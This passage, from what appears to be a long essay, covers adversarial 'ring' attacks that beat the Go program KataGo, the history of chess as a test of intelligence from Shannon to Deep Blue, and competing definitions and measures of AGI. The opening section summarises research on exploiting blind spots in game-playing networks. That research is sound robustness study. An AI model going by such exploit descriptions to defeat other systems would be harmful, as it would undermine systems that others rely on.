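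The failure is worse on very large boards. In release notes collected with KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the developers warn that the standard networks behave "extremely poorly and nonsensically" on boards much larger than 25 by 25. The rules are the same as on the usual board, so a person would not have to relearn the game. A network with additional training on large boards plays very strongly on them.

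When a rule changes, a program's search can apply the new rule while its network still estimates values under the old one. Suppose stalemate in chess became a win for the player who causes it. The search would correctly score every stalemate it reached, but the network would still rate many endings of king and pawn against king as draws, even though they were now wins. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind studied alternative chess rules in 2020 and retrained AlphaZero for each variant. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) found that simple changes to AlphaZero can greatly improve its performance in an altered environment, even with little search.

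### Did the programs ever understand Go?

The ring attack has led some people to conclude that Go programs never understood the game. The best evidence for this is that the programs generalise poorly. A person can learn the danger from a few examples and then defend rings of many shapes. KataGo trained on many ring positions and still failed on slightly different ones, which Tseng and colleagues say a human would find no harder.

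KataGo must understand something about Go to play as well as it does in positions it has never seen. Wang and colleagues rate its network, even without search, as comparable to one of Europe's top hundred players. Its failure with looped groups shows only that it lacks a reliable concept of whether such a group is safe.

The other explanation is that any player, human or machine, may have such weaknesses if someone attacks persistently enough. No human champion has played huge numbers of games against an opponent who could consult a copy of the champion's brain before every move. A champion would also remember earlier defeats, which the frozen KataGo could not do. Wu notes that looped groups confuse people at first too. People had used KataGo for years without exposing the weakness, so finding it took unusual effort.

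Pelrine's results are evidence that the two cases differ. Once he knew the trick, he could beat programs whose networks he had no access to. Human players would soon warn one another about a trick that won 14 games out of 15, and most could learn to avoid it.

The number of weaknesses also matters. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* contrasts one or two errors that more training could fix with an endless supply of new ones. The evidence is mixed, because most later attacks still used rings but the gift attack did not. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the follow-up research, suggests that the newer attacks resemble the horizon effect, with the disaster too many moves away for the network to detect. That explanation fits the attacks that stop working when KataGo searches more, but it fits the ring attacks less well, since some succeed even against very deep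 search.

Researchers could test these explanations by measuring how hard it is to find each new attack as they improve the defences. If the difficulty rose steeply, that would suggest a small number of fixable errors, while a continuing supply of easily found, unrelated attacks would suggest a more general failure. Researchers could also show people and programs the same few ring games, then test both on new shapes. This would measure how well each learns the concept, without giving people an unfair advantage for remembering earlier games when the program cannot.

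The claim about humans is harder to test because people, unlike a frozen network, keep learning as they play. Researchers could train attackers against a network that imitates human moves, such as the one KataGo's developers released in 2024, and then have experienced players face the resulting strategies repeatedly. If the players kept losing after studying their defeats, humans would have weaknesses much like KataGo's. If they lost once or twice and then adapted, the important difference between humans and KataGo would be how quickly people learn from a mistake.

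## Chess as a stand-in for general intelligence, 1950 to 1997

The debate over whether chess programs think began long before the one over whether Go programs understand Go. In the 1950s, leading AI researchers expected to learn something about intelligence in general from a machine that mastered chess. By the time Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, some of the best-known people in the field had decided that they could learn very little about it from such a machine.

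### Why chess seemed to require intelligence

Educated Europeans had long regarded chess as a high point of human thought. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess machine that went on to beat Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon, with a person hidden inside choosing the moves. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how such machines led people to ask what was distinctive about human thinking. The computer industry of the 1950s and 1960s also connected chess with intelligence, and some employers looked for chess players when hiring programmers. The Computer History Museum also attributes the connection to a philosophical tradition, inherited by the founders of AI, that identified intelligence with logic and problem-solving and gave less weight to bodily, emotional and social abilities.

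In his 1950 paper, Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The rules and goal are exact, the game is neither trivial nor too difficult, its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer, and people generally believe that skilful play requires thinking. Only the last reason connects chess with intelligence, since the first three are matters of convenience. Shannon argued that if a machine played well, people would have to either admit that machines can think or "further restrict" their concept of thinking.

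Shannon thought chess might have no practical importance, but he hoped the methods would carry over to other problems, such as translating languages, designing circuits and orchestrating a melody. He wrote in Scientific American in February 1950 that the machine's chief weakness was that it could not learn from its mistakes.

### The claims of 1957 and 1958

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon also predicted in it that, within the same ten years, a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music of real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or statements about programs.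 He expected machines eventually to handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds, so the chess title was only one sign of a much broader ability.

The best-known claim about chess comes from another 1958 paper, *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, by Newell, Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw. They called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They wrote this when chess programs could barely beat a beginner. Ensmenger misattributes the passage to a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase, which makes it look like a defence of an established field.

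They also attached the condition that a program had to find good moves for the right reasons, and they presented their own work as a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought. Deep Blue relied on searching far more positions than any person could, so it would not have met this condition however many games it won.

Their own program played badly, losing in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Simon's deadline passed in November 1967, and his chess forecast came true only 29 and a half years later, when Deep Blue won. Simon never withdrew the forecasts. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange, he called all four a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again for the same reasons. McCarthy's timing was much better. In 1989 he thought it plausible that a program would be able to beat the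 world champion within ten years, probably with special chess hardware. Deep Blue did so eight years later.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon also worked directly on a program that could solve many kinds of problems. Their General Problem Solver, or GPS, appeared two years after Simon's speech. Given a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted operations, it compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If that operation was not yet possible, GPS first worked on making it possible.

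One problem it worked on was the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The difference is the number of people still on the wrong bank, and the operations are boat trips. The same procedure worked on exercises in logic, where the operations were twelve rules for rewriting formulas. Eight made large changes and four made small ones, such as swapping two symbols. To plan a solution, the program could ignore the small changes, solve the simpler problem that remained, and use the result as a guide.

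GPS's core procedure contained nothing specific to boats or logic, whereas a chess program's evaluation function is useless outside chess. GPS was therefore closer to a general system than any chess program of its time. But a person first had to describe each problem in the form GPS required. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people do most of the difficult work when they turn a messy problem into one with a defined goal and a fixed set of moves.

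GPS was also weak and never got far beyond puzzles of this size. In December 1962 Newell listed problems in organising such programs and admitted that most remained at least partly unsolved. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), he focused increasingly on the limitations that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

Narrower methods were already doing better on single tasks. The Logic Theorist, an earlier program by the same group, used human-style rules of thumb and proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. Hao Wang's program, which did not use such rules, proved all 52 in less than five minutes.

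### Dreyfus and the program that beat him

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed artificial intelligence research for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He saw early success followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving and translation, and thought researchers had misunderstood how people think.

Dreyfus's main example from chess was a transcript that Simon himself had used. The player first notices that an opposing rook is undefended, and only then works through moves and replies. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out"; search programs did only the second. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus thought this was far too few for the player to have found the rook by checking every possibility.

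The player may have checked many more positions unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that if unconscious counting were fast and accurate, the player would have no reason to switch to slow conscious counting, and if it were not, doing the same thing consciously would not help. He overlooked the possibility that a quick, rough search can select candidates for a slow, careful one, much as the shallow rounds of iterative deepening determine which moves a chess engine tries first.

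Dreyfus concluded that significant progress in activities such as chess would require an entirely different kind of computer. He wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. An AI newsletter printed the game alongside his sentence about amateur chess. He protested that he had stated a fact about existing programs, not made a prediction. That year Mac Hack also became the first program to beat a person in official tournament play.

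Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, argued that the program put Dreyfus in a dilemma. If he dismissed it because it was not world champion and did not think like a person, his warnings applied only to a goal far beyond ordinary human ability. If he accepted it as significant progress, his method of judging what computers could do had failed. Papert also complained that Dreyfus presented technical difficulties that Newell and Simon had openly reported as obstacles for every possible program.

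Ensmenger considers the lost game irrelevant to Dreyfus's larger critique. The loss did not contradict his account of human play, and later research also found that chess players rely heavily on recognising patterns. But Mac Hack's results counted against his claim that digital computers were close to their limit. Deep Blue later beat the world champion almost entirely by counting out, which supports Papert's warning that our impression of how we think does not show how a machine must work to get the same result. AlphaZero's network later picked out promising moves before any search, so digital computers could also do something like zeroing in.

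### Hofstadter's speculation

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that there would never be chess programs that could beat anyone. He thought a program that strong would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. If asked to play, it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. This claim is stronger than Newell, Shaw and Simon's because it treats general intelligence as a requirement for beating everyone.

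In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Ernest Davis judged that events had thoroughly disproved this prediction. He was writing after the first match between Kasparov and Deep Blue, when the machine could already beat almost anyone but could not answer an elementary question such as whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about the value of abstraction. Kasparov had won the 1996 match by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Deep Blue's victory the following year weakened this example, but Davis had expected the ability to abstract to remain enormously valuable even if it no longer decided chess matches. Kellin Pelrine's wins at Go are a better example, since he learned a weakness from one program's games and then used it against others.

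Hofstadter himself had changed his mind in February 1996, after Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match against Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought," he said, but now he realised it didn't. He still regarded Kasparov as a deep thinker, but said a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. The Spokesman-Review reported these remarks in 1996, although Ensmenger connects them with the 1997 match.

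Kasparov drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same game. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he wrote that he had his first glimpse of artificial intelligence when Deep Blue offered a pawn without a forced way of winning it back. He thought it was a very human move. Kasparov was judging the move itself, whereas Hofstadter was considering how the machine had produced it. Deep Blue's developers did not call it intelligent. They said that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would run out and the machine would stay where it was.

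### Fruit flies and racing flies

Chess could be a useful research problem even if it was not the summit of human thought. In 1965 the mathematician Alexander Kronrod called it the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. He had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess at a Soviet physics institute. McCarthy explained that fruit flies are less useful than elephants, but they produce a new generation every two weeks and a thousand fit in a bottle. Chess was similarly convenient because it poses varied intellectual problems and lets researchers compare a program with people at every level of skill.

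A month after Kasparov's defeat, McCarthy complained in *AI as Sport* (1997) that the field had wasted this opportunity. He wrote that if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, they would have some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

McCarthy named three human methods that chess programs had abandoned or never acquired. People consider only a few promising moves. They can reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position, which an early Soviet program could also do. They also divide a position into parts, study each separately, and then consider how they affect one another. He expected that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as usual, while existing kinds of program could not search deeply. He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing power, such as one second per move on a standard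 machine, so that winning would require better ideas.

Later programs support some of McCarthy's views. He considered dividing the board absolutely necessary for Go. AlphaGo's designers wrote no separate procedure for it, though its networks may have learned something similar. KataGo's standard networks play nonsensically on boards much larger than those they trained on, which is close to what he expected of programs playing wide chess. In 1989 he also predicted that radically new ideas would make search thousands or even millions of times more efficient. AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than Stockfish, though it needed far more computation for each one.

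### Ensmenger's explanation

Ensmenger, a historian of computing, attributes the emphasis on competition in computer chess to the culture around chess as well as to the game itself. He models his argument on Robert Kohler's history of the fruit fly in genetics. Flies fitted easily into laboratory life, so research that suited them flourished, while other subjects, such as embryology, received less attention.

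Checkers and Go also have exact rules, but chess offered Western researchers much more. Players had already recorded a huge number of games, openings and puzzles in a notation that computers could use. Programmers could measure their progress with ratings, while people working on language or reasoning had no comparable measure. Tournaments provided rules, regular deadlines and publicity, especially when Soviet and American programs played each other during the Cold War. From 1980, the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion.

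Minimax search did well in these conditions. It was so simple that Peter Jennings could fit his 1976 program Microchess into 1,024 bytes of memory. A hobbyist could change the evaluation function without breaking the rest of the program, then test the change by playing some games. The same program also played better on a faster computer. After Chess 4.0 won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Shannon's selective Type B approach.

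Ensmenger argues that researchers therefore pursued small improvements in playing strength and neglected methods that might have worked in other areas. Computers got much better at chess, but the work produced few new theories of human thought or of computation. He wrote in 2011 that computer chess had not found a second use, as the fruit fly had when geneticists used it to study wild populations.

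### How well the explanation holds up

Ensmenger's main point, that Deep Blue contributed little to a general theory of intelligence, is fair, because nearly all the knowledge built into the machine applied only to chess. The published accounts of Deep Blue do not support his details, however. He portrays the approach as a largely mechanical search that needed little knowledge of chess, but the designers built a great deal of chess knowledge into the evaluation function. He also says that IBM never explained the machine to researchers' satisfaction, but the designers did describe the chips and the search.

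He also exaggerates when he says that performance rose in proportion to processing power. The number of positions searched does rise in proportion, but search depth increases much more slowly, because even with the best possible move order, each extra ply multiplies the work by about √35, or nearly six.

It is also doubtful that minimax won mainly because it suited chess culture. In *The Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence Research* (1991), five computer chess researchers, including Levinson and Hsu, agreed that their community had put performance above everything else, but added that chess had proved too hard for many of the AI techniques tried on it. Programs full of human rules of thumb lost to faster programs with less knowledge. Selective search later returned in a safer form, so minimax did not shut it out permanently.

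Ensmenger's broadest claim is that chess diverted AI research as a whole. He places chess's main influence in the 1970s but does not measure how many researchers or how much money it attracted. By the 1980s much of the field had turned to expert systems, which apply large collections of handwritten rules to practical problems. Levinson and colleagues complained that the AI community did not appreciate chess, and McCarthy recalled that funders often dismissed it as frivolous. He once persuaded an official at DARPA, the American military research agency, that a student's thesis on chess tactics was worthwhile, but the official asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support. These accounts suggest that minimax narrowed computer chess far more than it narrowed AI as a whole.

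Chess was also more useful to science than the tournament record suggests. Simon and Chase's 1973 article on skill in human players was cited more than 981 times, according to Ensmenger. McCarthy mentions Barbara Liskov's finding that chess books do not give a complete procedure for winning certain endgames. Their advice is closer to a way of telling whether one position is better than another.

Ensmenger wrote before AlphaGo, and researchers have since returned to chess. AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go. Other researchers have used chess to predict human mistakes and to look for teachable ideas in a neural network. But the decisive advances came first in backgammon and Go, where minimax worked poorly, and Ensmenger had reported that some researchers hoped for such advances from Go. His claim that minimax made chess less productive for research has therefore held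 up better than his claim that chess was finished as a research subject.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. The Computer History Museum gives the example of search, which was once a central technique of AI but which many people now see as ordinary computing. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* compares Deep Blue to a calculator. People need their minds to do arithmetic, but when a calculator does it, we conclude that arithmetic doesn't require a mind.

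The standard for intelligence can seem to shift, because no achievement by a machine ever seems to count. Papert made an early version of this complaint. He thought Dreyfus sometimes used "intelligence" to mean ordinary human ability and sometimes to mean an infallible kind that neither machines nor people have.

People can also have a good reason to think less of a test. Roitblat points out that passing a test does not show how the machine passed it, and the machine may have used a method that works only on that test. Winning at chess therefore does not show that a machine is generally intelligent, even though a generally intelligent machine could learn to win.

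A win can still be evidence of general intelligence. Its strength depends on how likely a narrow machine would be to win too. Suppose someone gives a machine a 10 per cent chance of being generally intelligent and thinks that a machine of that kind would beat the champion 90 per cent of the time. After a win, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Chance that a narrow machine would win | Chance that the winner is generally intelligent |
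|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% |

In 1979, Hofstadter came close to the view that beating the world chess champion would be strong evidence of a machine's general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a narrow machine could beat the champion, which moves everyone towards the view that a win is no evidence of general intelligence. This shift reflects a new estimate of what narrow machines can do, not a new meaning of "generally intelligent".

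Chess skill may still be better evidence of general intelligence in people than in machines, because people use the same brain for everything else and cannot examine millions of positions. Roitblat makes a similar point about intelligence tests, whose designers assume that the test taker has a human mind.

People's earlier statements and their reasons for changing their minds help show whether they changed their standard for intelligence after the fact or learned that chess was a poor test of it. Newell, Shaw and Simon asked for human-like reasoning in 1958, so anyone who discounts Deep Blue for lacking it is applying an old standard. Hofstadter had made a definite prediction, and he openly gave up the belief behind it because of how the machine worked. He could keep his concept of thinking and drop the assumption that chess requires it, an option that Shannon's dilemma leaves out.

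Critics move the goalposts if they reject a success merely because a machine achieved it, or if they demand a new test each time without explaining what was wrong with the last one. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argued after the match that the true test was creativity, such as the ability to write fiction. Although the timing looks suspicious, he gave a reason for rejecting chess as the test, since it can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations. Simon's 1957 forecasts had also included creative work. Even so, a fiction-writing test could fail as chess did unless someone first had good grounds for thinking that no narrow method could pass it.

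## How "narrow" and "general" were named, defined and measured

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, researchers had no settled name for a machine that could do one thing very well and nothing else. The best-known division of AI into two kinds, strong and weak, came from the philosopher John Searle. It concerned whether a machine could have a mind, not how many tasks it could do.

### Strong and weak AI

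In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, because they let researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. He used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things. He had no objection to weak AI but argued that strong AI is false.

Searle's argument is now known as the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer following those rules would do, yet he understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

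One reply is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he contained the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders can respond that the memorised rules form a second system inside him, which understands Chinese even though the English speaker doesn't. Searle thought this assumed what it was supposed to prove.

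This dispute doesn't depend on how many tasks a program can do. Searle's main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. The program was narrow, but people could still make the strong AI claim about it. And if Searle is right, a program could do every kind of intellectual work and still have no mind.

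### From "real AI" to AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. He added that they need not be conscious, which set Searle's question aside. He worried about factories and armies that could run without people, who get tired and sometimes refuse to fight.

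The AI community did not take up Gubrud's term. In April 2001, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was still calling his goal "real AI" in *The Webmind AI Engine*. About a year later, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject and thought *Real AI* would be too controversial a title. Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that he had emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "artificial general intelligence".

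In a later interview Goertzel was less sure whether it had been Legg or Peter Voss, another AI researcher. Voss was certainly using the abbreviation AGI by August 2002, when he published *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a draft chapter for the book. That draft and Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) both give the book's working title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The editors eventually dropped the first part. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

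The obvious alternative to "AGI" was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that it implied existing systems were weak, which seemed insulting to the people who built them and didn't suit Deep Blue, a rather strong chess player. The phrase also already had Searle's meaning in philosophy. "AGI" contained the familiar "AI" and recalled the g factor, the general ability that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

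Goertzel didn't think the name "artificial general intelligence" was perfect. He thought that "artificial" suggested a mere tool, that nobody had a clear definition of intelligence, and that no real system would ever be totally general.

### Who coined "narrow AI"

Kurzweil often gets the credit for the term "narrow AI". In an August 2005 essay for Forbes, quoted in Treder's *Advanced Human Intelligence* (2005), he defined it as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) defines strong AI as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. Kurzweil therefore kept Searle's word "strong" but used it to describe the breadth of a machine's intelligence rather than whether it has a mind. His definition of narrow AI also required a machine to be good at its task, so a chess program that lost to beginners would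 not qualify, although most people would now call it narrow.

The term "narrow AI" predates the 2005 essay. In an October 2002 email discussion, Goertzel was already contrasting it with AGI and giving Deep Blue as an example. He may not have coined it, since Goertzel (2007) said he believed he had picked it up from one of Kurzweil's books. If he was right, the book must have come out before *The Singularity Is Near*, which was also published in 2005. Kurzweil is a plausible source, but the evidence is Goertzel's memory. AI researchers had also long described expert systems as working in narrow domains, so several people could have shortened the phrase independently.

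Goertzel placed AGI between narrow AI and a totally general intelligence that could solve any problem, and admitted that the definition was fuzzy. He contrasted Deep Blue, which plays chess, with an AGI, which should be able to learn a new game from examples and work out the rules for itself. AlphaZero would fail this test because it needed to be given the rules, while MuZero comes closer.

Voss also treated generality as a matter of degree, ranging from fixed responses to a dog's ability to learn to a person's. He thought generality greatly reduced efficiency. He wrote that, other things being equal, Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose disease.

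### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg went on to study in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had worked out the mathematics of a totally general agent with unlimited computing power. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the two proposed to measure "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_(μ in E) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far;
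- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward;
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment;
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment;
- Υ(π), the agent's intelligence, is the sum over all environments.

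The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. Without a weighting like this, the sum over infinitely many environments could grow without limit.

Suppose an agent consists of a perfect chess table, the complete "dictionary" that Shannon imagined, and wins every game against a weak opponent. The program for this environment has to contain the rules and the opponent, so its length might be roughly that of Microchess, which fitted into 1,024 bytes, or 8,192 bits. The table would then earn 2^(−8192), or about 10^(−2466), from chess. It would also earn a little reward by accident in other environments, since some reward almost any action.

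A simple trial-and-error learner that got half the available reward in a single 10-bit environment would score 1/2,048 from that environment alone. By comparison, perfect chess adds practically nothing to the score, which fits the idea that a chess table is narrow. But the formula does not include the agent's size, training or method of calculation, so even an impossibly large table would get a very high score if it had a good answer for every environment.

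The formula also combines breadth and strength into one number. If three environments have equal weight, an agent that scores 0.9 in one and 0 in the others gets the same total as an agent that scores 0.3 in all three, although the second is more general. Goertzel presented a separate formal definition of generality at a conference in 2010 to distinguish how general an intelligence is from how much of it there is.

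No procedure can calculate K for every environment, so researchers can only approximate the measure, for example by testing agents on a sample of short programs. K also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in three-bit command for the chess environment, that environment would have a weight of 1/8, and the chess table would look intelligent. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that the measure is entirely subjective, because no language is the objectively correct choice.

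### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Voss had written in 2002 that the mark of a generally intelligent system is being able to acquire knowledge and skills, not having a lot of them. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built a measure on a similar idea. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights and averages, his formula for one task is

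skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the information about the solution that the system contains before it starts learning, and experience is the relevant information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the final solution that the training examples do not supply. The system's intelligence is its average over the tasks in a stated range, so the result depends on the range the researcher chooses.

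Suppose two programs reach a skill of 1 on a new game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both have priors of 0.1, but the first uses 0.4 units of experience and the second uses 4.9. The first scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1, and the second scores 0.5/(0.1 + 4.9) = 0.1. The first is ten times as intelligent by this measure, although they play equally well.

Chollet divides by priors and experience because, in his view, developers can give a system any level of skill with enough of either. Deep Blue's skill came mostly from priors, such as its 8,000 evaluation features, while AlphaGo Zero's came mostly from experience. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, about 27 times as many as a person would play in fifty years at ten a day. At the extreme, a perfect chess table already contains the answer to every position, so it has nothing left to generalise and scores 0.

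Perhaps self-play should not count entirely as experience. A person who spends an evening working through variations in a single position also generates new examples, and we would normally call that thinking. If self-play is partly thinking, less of AlphaGo Zero's skill came from experience than we would conclude from the number of games it played.

Chollet's quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. He therefore published a set of puzzles called ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require little prior knowledge beyond objects, counting and basic geometry. Developers can still raise the score somewhat by using more computation. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on one set of ARC puzzles, and 87.5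 per cent with 172 times as much computation. The organisers have since published harder versions and report costs along with scores.

### The Levels of AGI grid

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind took a less mathematical approach. They sorted systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This table shows most of their grid:

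| Level | Compared with people | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
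| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none |

AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins. The last column predates today's much stronger language models.

The grid puts Deep Blue one level below Stockfish, which fits the much thinner evidence for Deep Blue. But percentiles describe ordinary performance, and the ring attack beat Go programs that were better than every human in normal games, so a claim to level 5 needs to state the conditions under which it holds.

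The grid measures performance more finely than generality, which has only two columns. Stockfish and AlphaZero share a cell, although AlphaZero's training method was much more general. Morris and her colleagues did not settle which tasks a general system must perform, or how many, and left building a suitable test to later work. A perfect chess table would belong at level 5 in the narrow column, though it would score almost nothing on Legg and Hutter's measure and zero on Chollet's.

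Other definitions also focus more on performance than on generality. The timeline *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* lists 21 definitions from 1947 to early 2025. It classes 16 as concerning performance and six as concerning generality, which it defines as the ability to learn tasks that a system hasn't seen.

### Objections to the idea of generality

Some critics reject the word "general" because they think no real intelligence is fully general. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote in 2022 that people should retire the term AGI. Human intelligence seems general to us, he argued, because we can only think of intellectual tasks that we can grasp, and those are a tiny part of all possible tasks.

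Suppose someone rearranged the 64 squares of a chessboard in a fixed but random order and let the pieces move as if the squares were still in their old places. The game would be mathematically the same, and a tablebase would work as before once its squares were relabelled. A grandmaster would struggle, because a bishop's diagonal would be scattered over the board. Much of human chess skill depends on eyes and brains that are good at seeing lines and neighbouring objects.

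A mathematical result also supports LeCun's position. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with every problem weighted the same. A method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. Legg and Hutter avoid this result by giving simple environments more weight, but then an agent is general only relative to that weighting.

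This objection refutes total generality, which few people claim. One system can still be more general than another, and Goertzel and LeCun both accept, in some form, that systems differ in degree of generality or in likeness to humans. Goertzel had already made the same point about the word, and LeCun proposed "human-level AI" as a replacement.

A second objection to that replacement is that human breadth is an arbitrary standard. Evolution gave people good social judgement and poor memory for long numbers, and there is no reason to expect a machine to have the same mixture. A system could be more versatile than any person and still fail a human-level test because it lacked one ability. Goertzel also disliked the phrase "human level intelligence".

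Whether the standard is arbitrary depends on its purpose. Gubrud wanted to know when machines could replace people in factories and armies, so the range of human abilities was the right standard for his question. The same applies to the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's "employment test" of 2005, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Human abilities are a weaker standard for measuring how general a system is in itself.

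Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI mainly as a goal. They argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus, in which researchers only appear to be working towards the same thing, and makes vague results harder to refute. They add that incentives can lead people to adopt a goal with little scientific merit, citing OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

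Their most relevant complaint is about what they call generality debt, the habit of relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They list eight meanings of generality in machine learning and say that most papers fail to choose one. For instance, a system might perform many predefined tasks, or it might be trainable for any task. AlphaZero's training method has some generality in the second sense, but each trained network has almost none in the first.

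Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specific goals, several competing approaches and wider participation in choosing them. They are also sceptical of ARC because it becomes one more benchmark for companies to chase. They acknowledge that *Levels of AGI* calls for an open examination of the disagreements. Their case against a single goal is strong, but much of it concerns how institutions use the word. A researcher who lists the tasks can still show that one system handles more kinds of task than another.

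### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

More recent definitions mostly still use humans as the standard, but they differ on which humans AI must match and how completely. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* notes how much this differs from OpenAI's own definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Matching people in many fields is an easier target.

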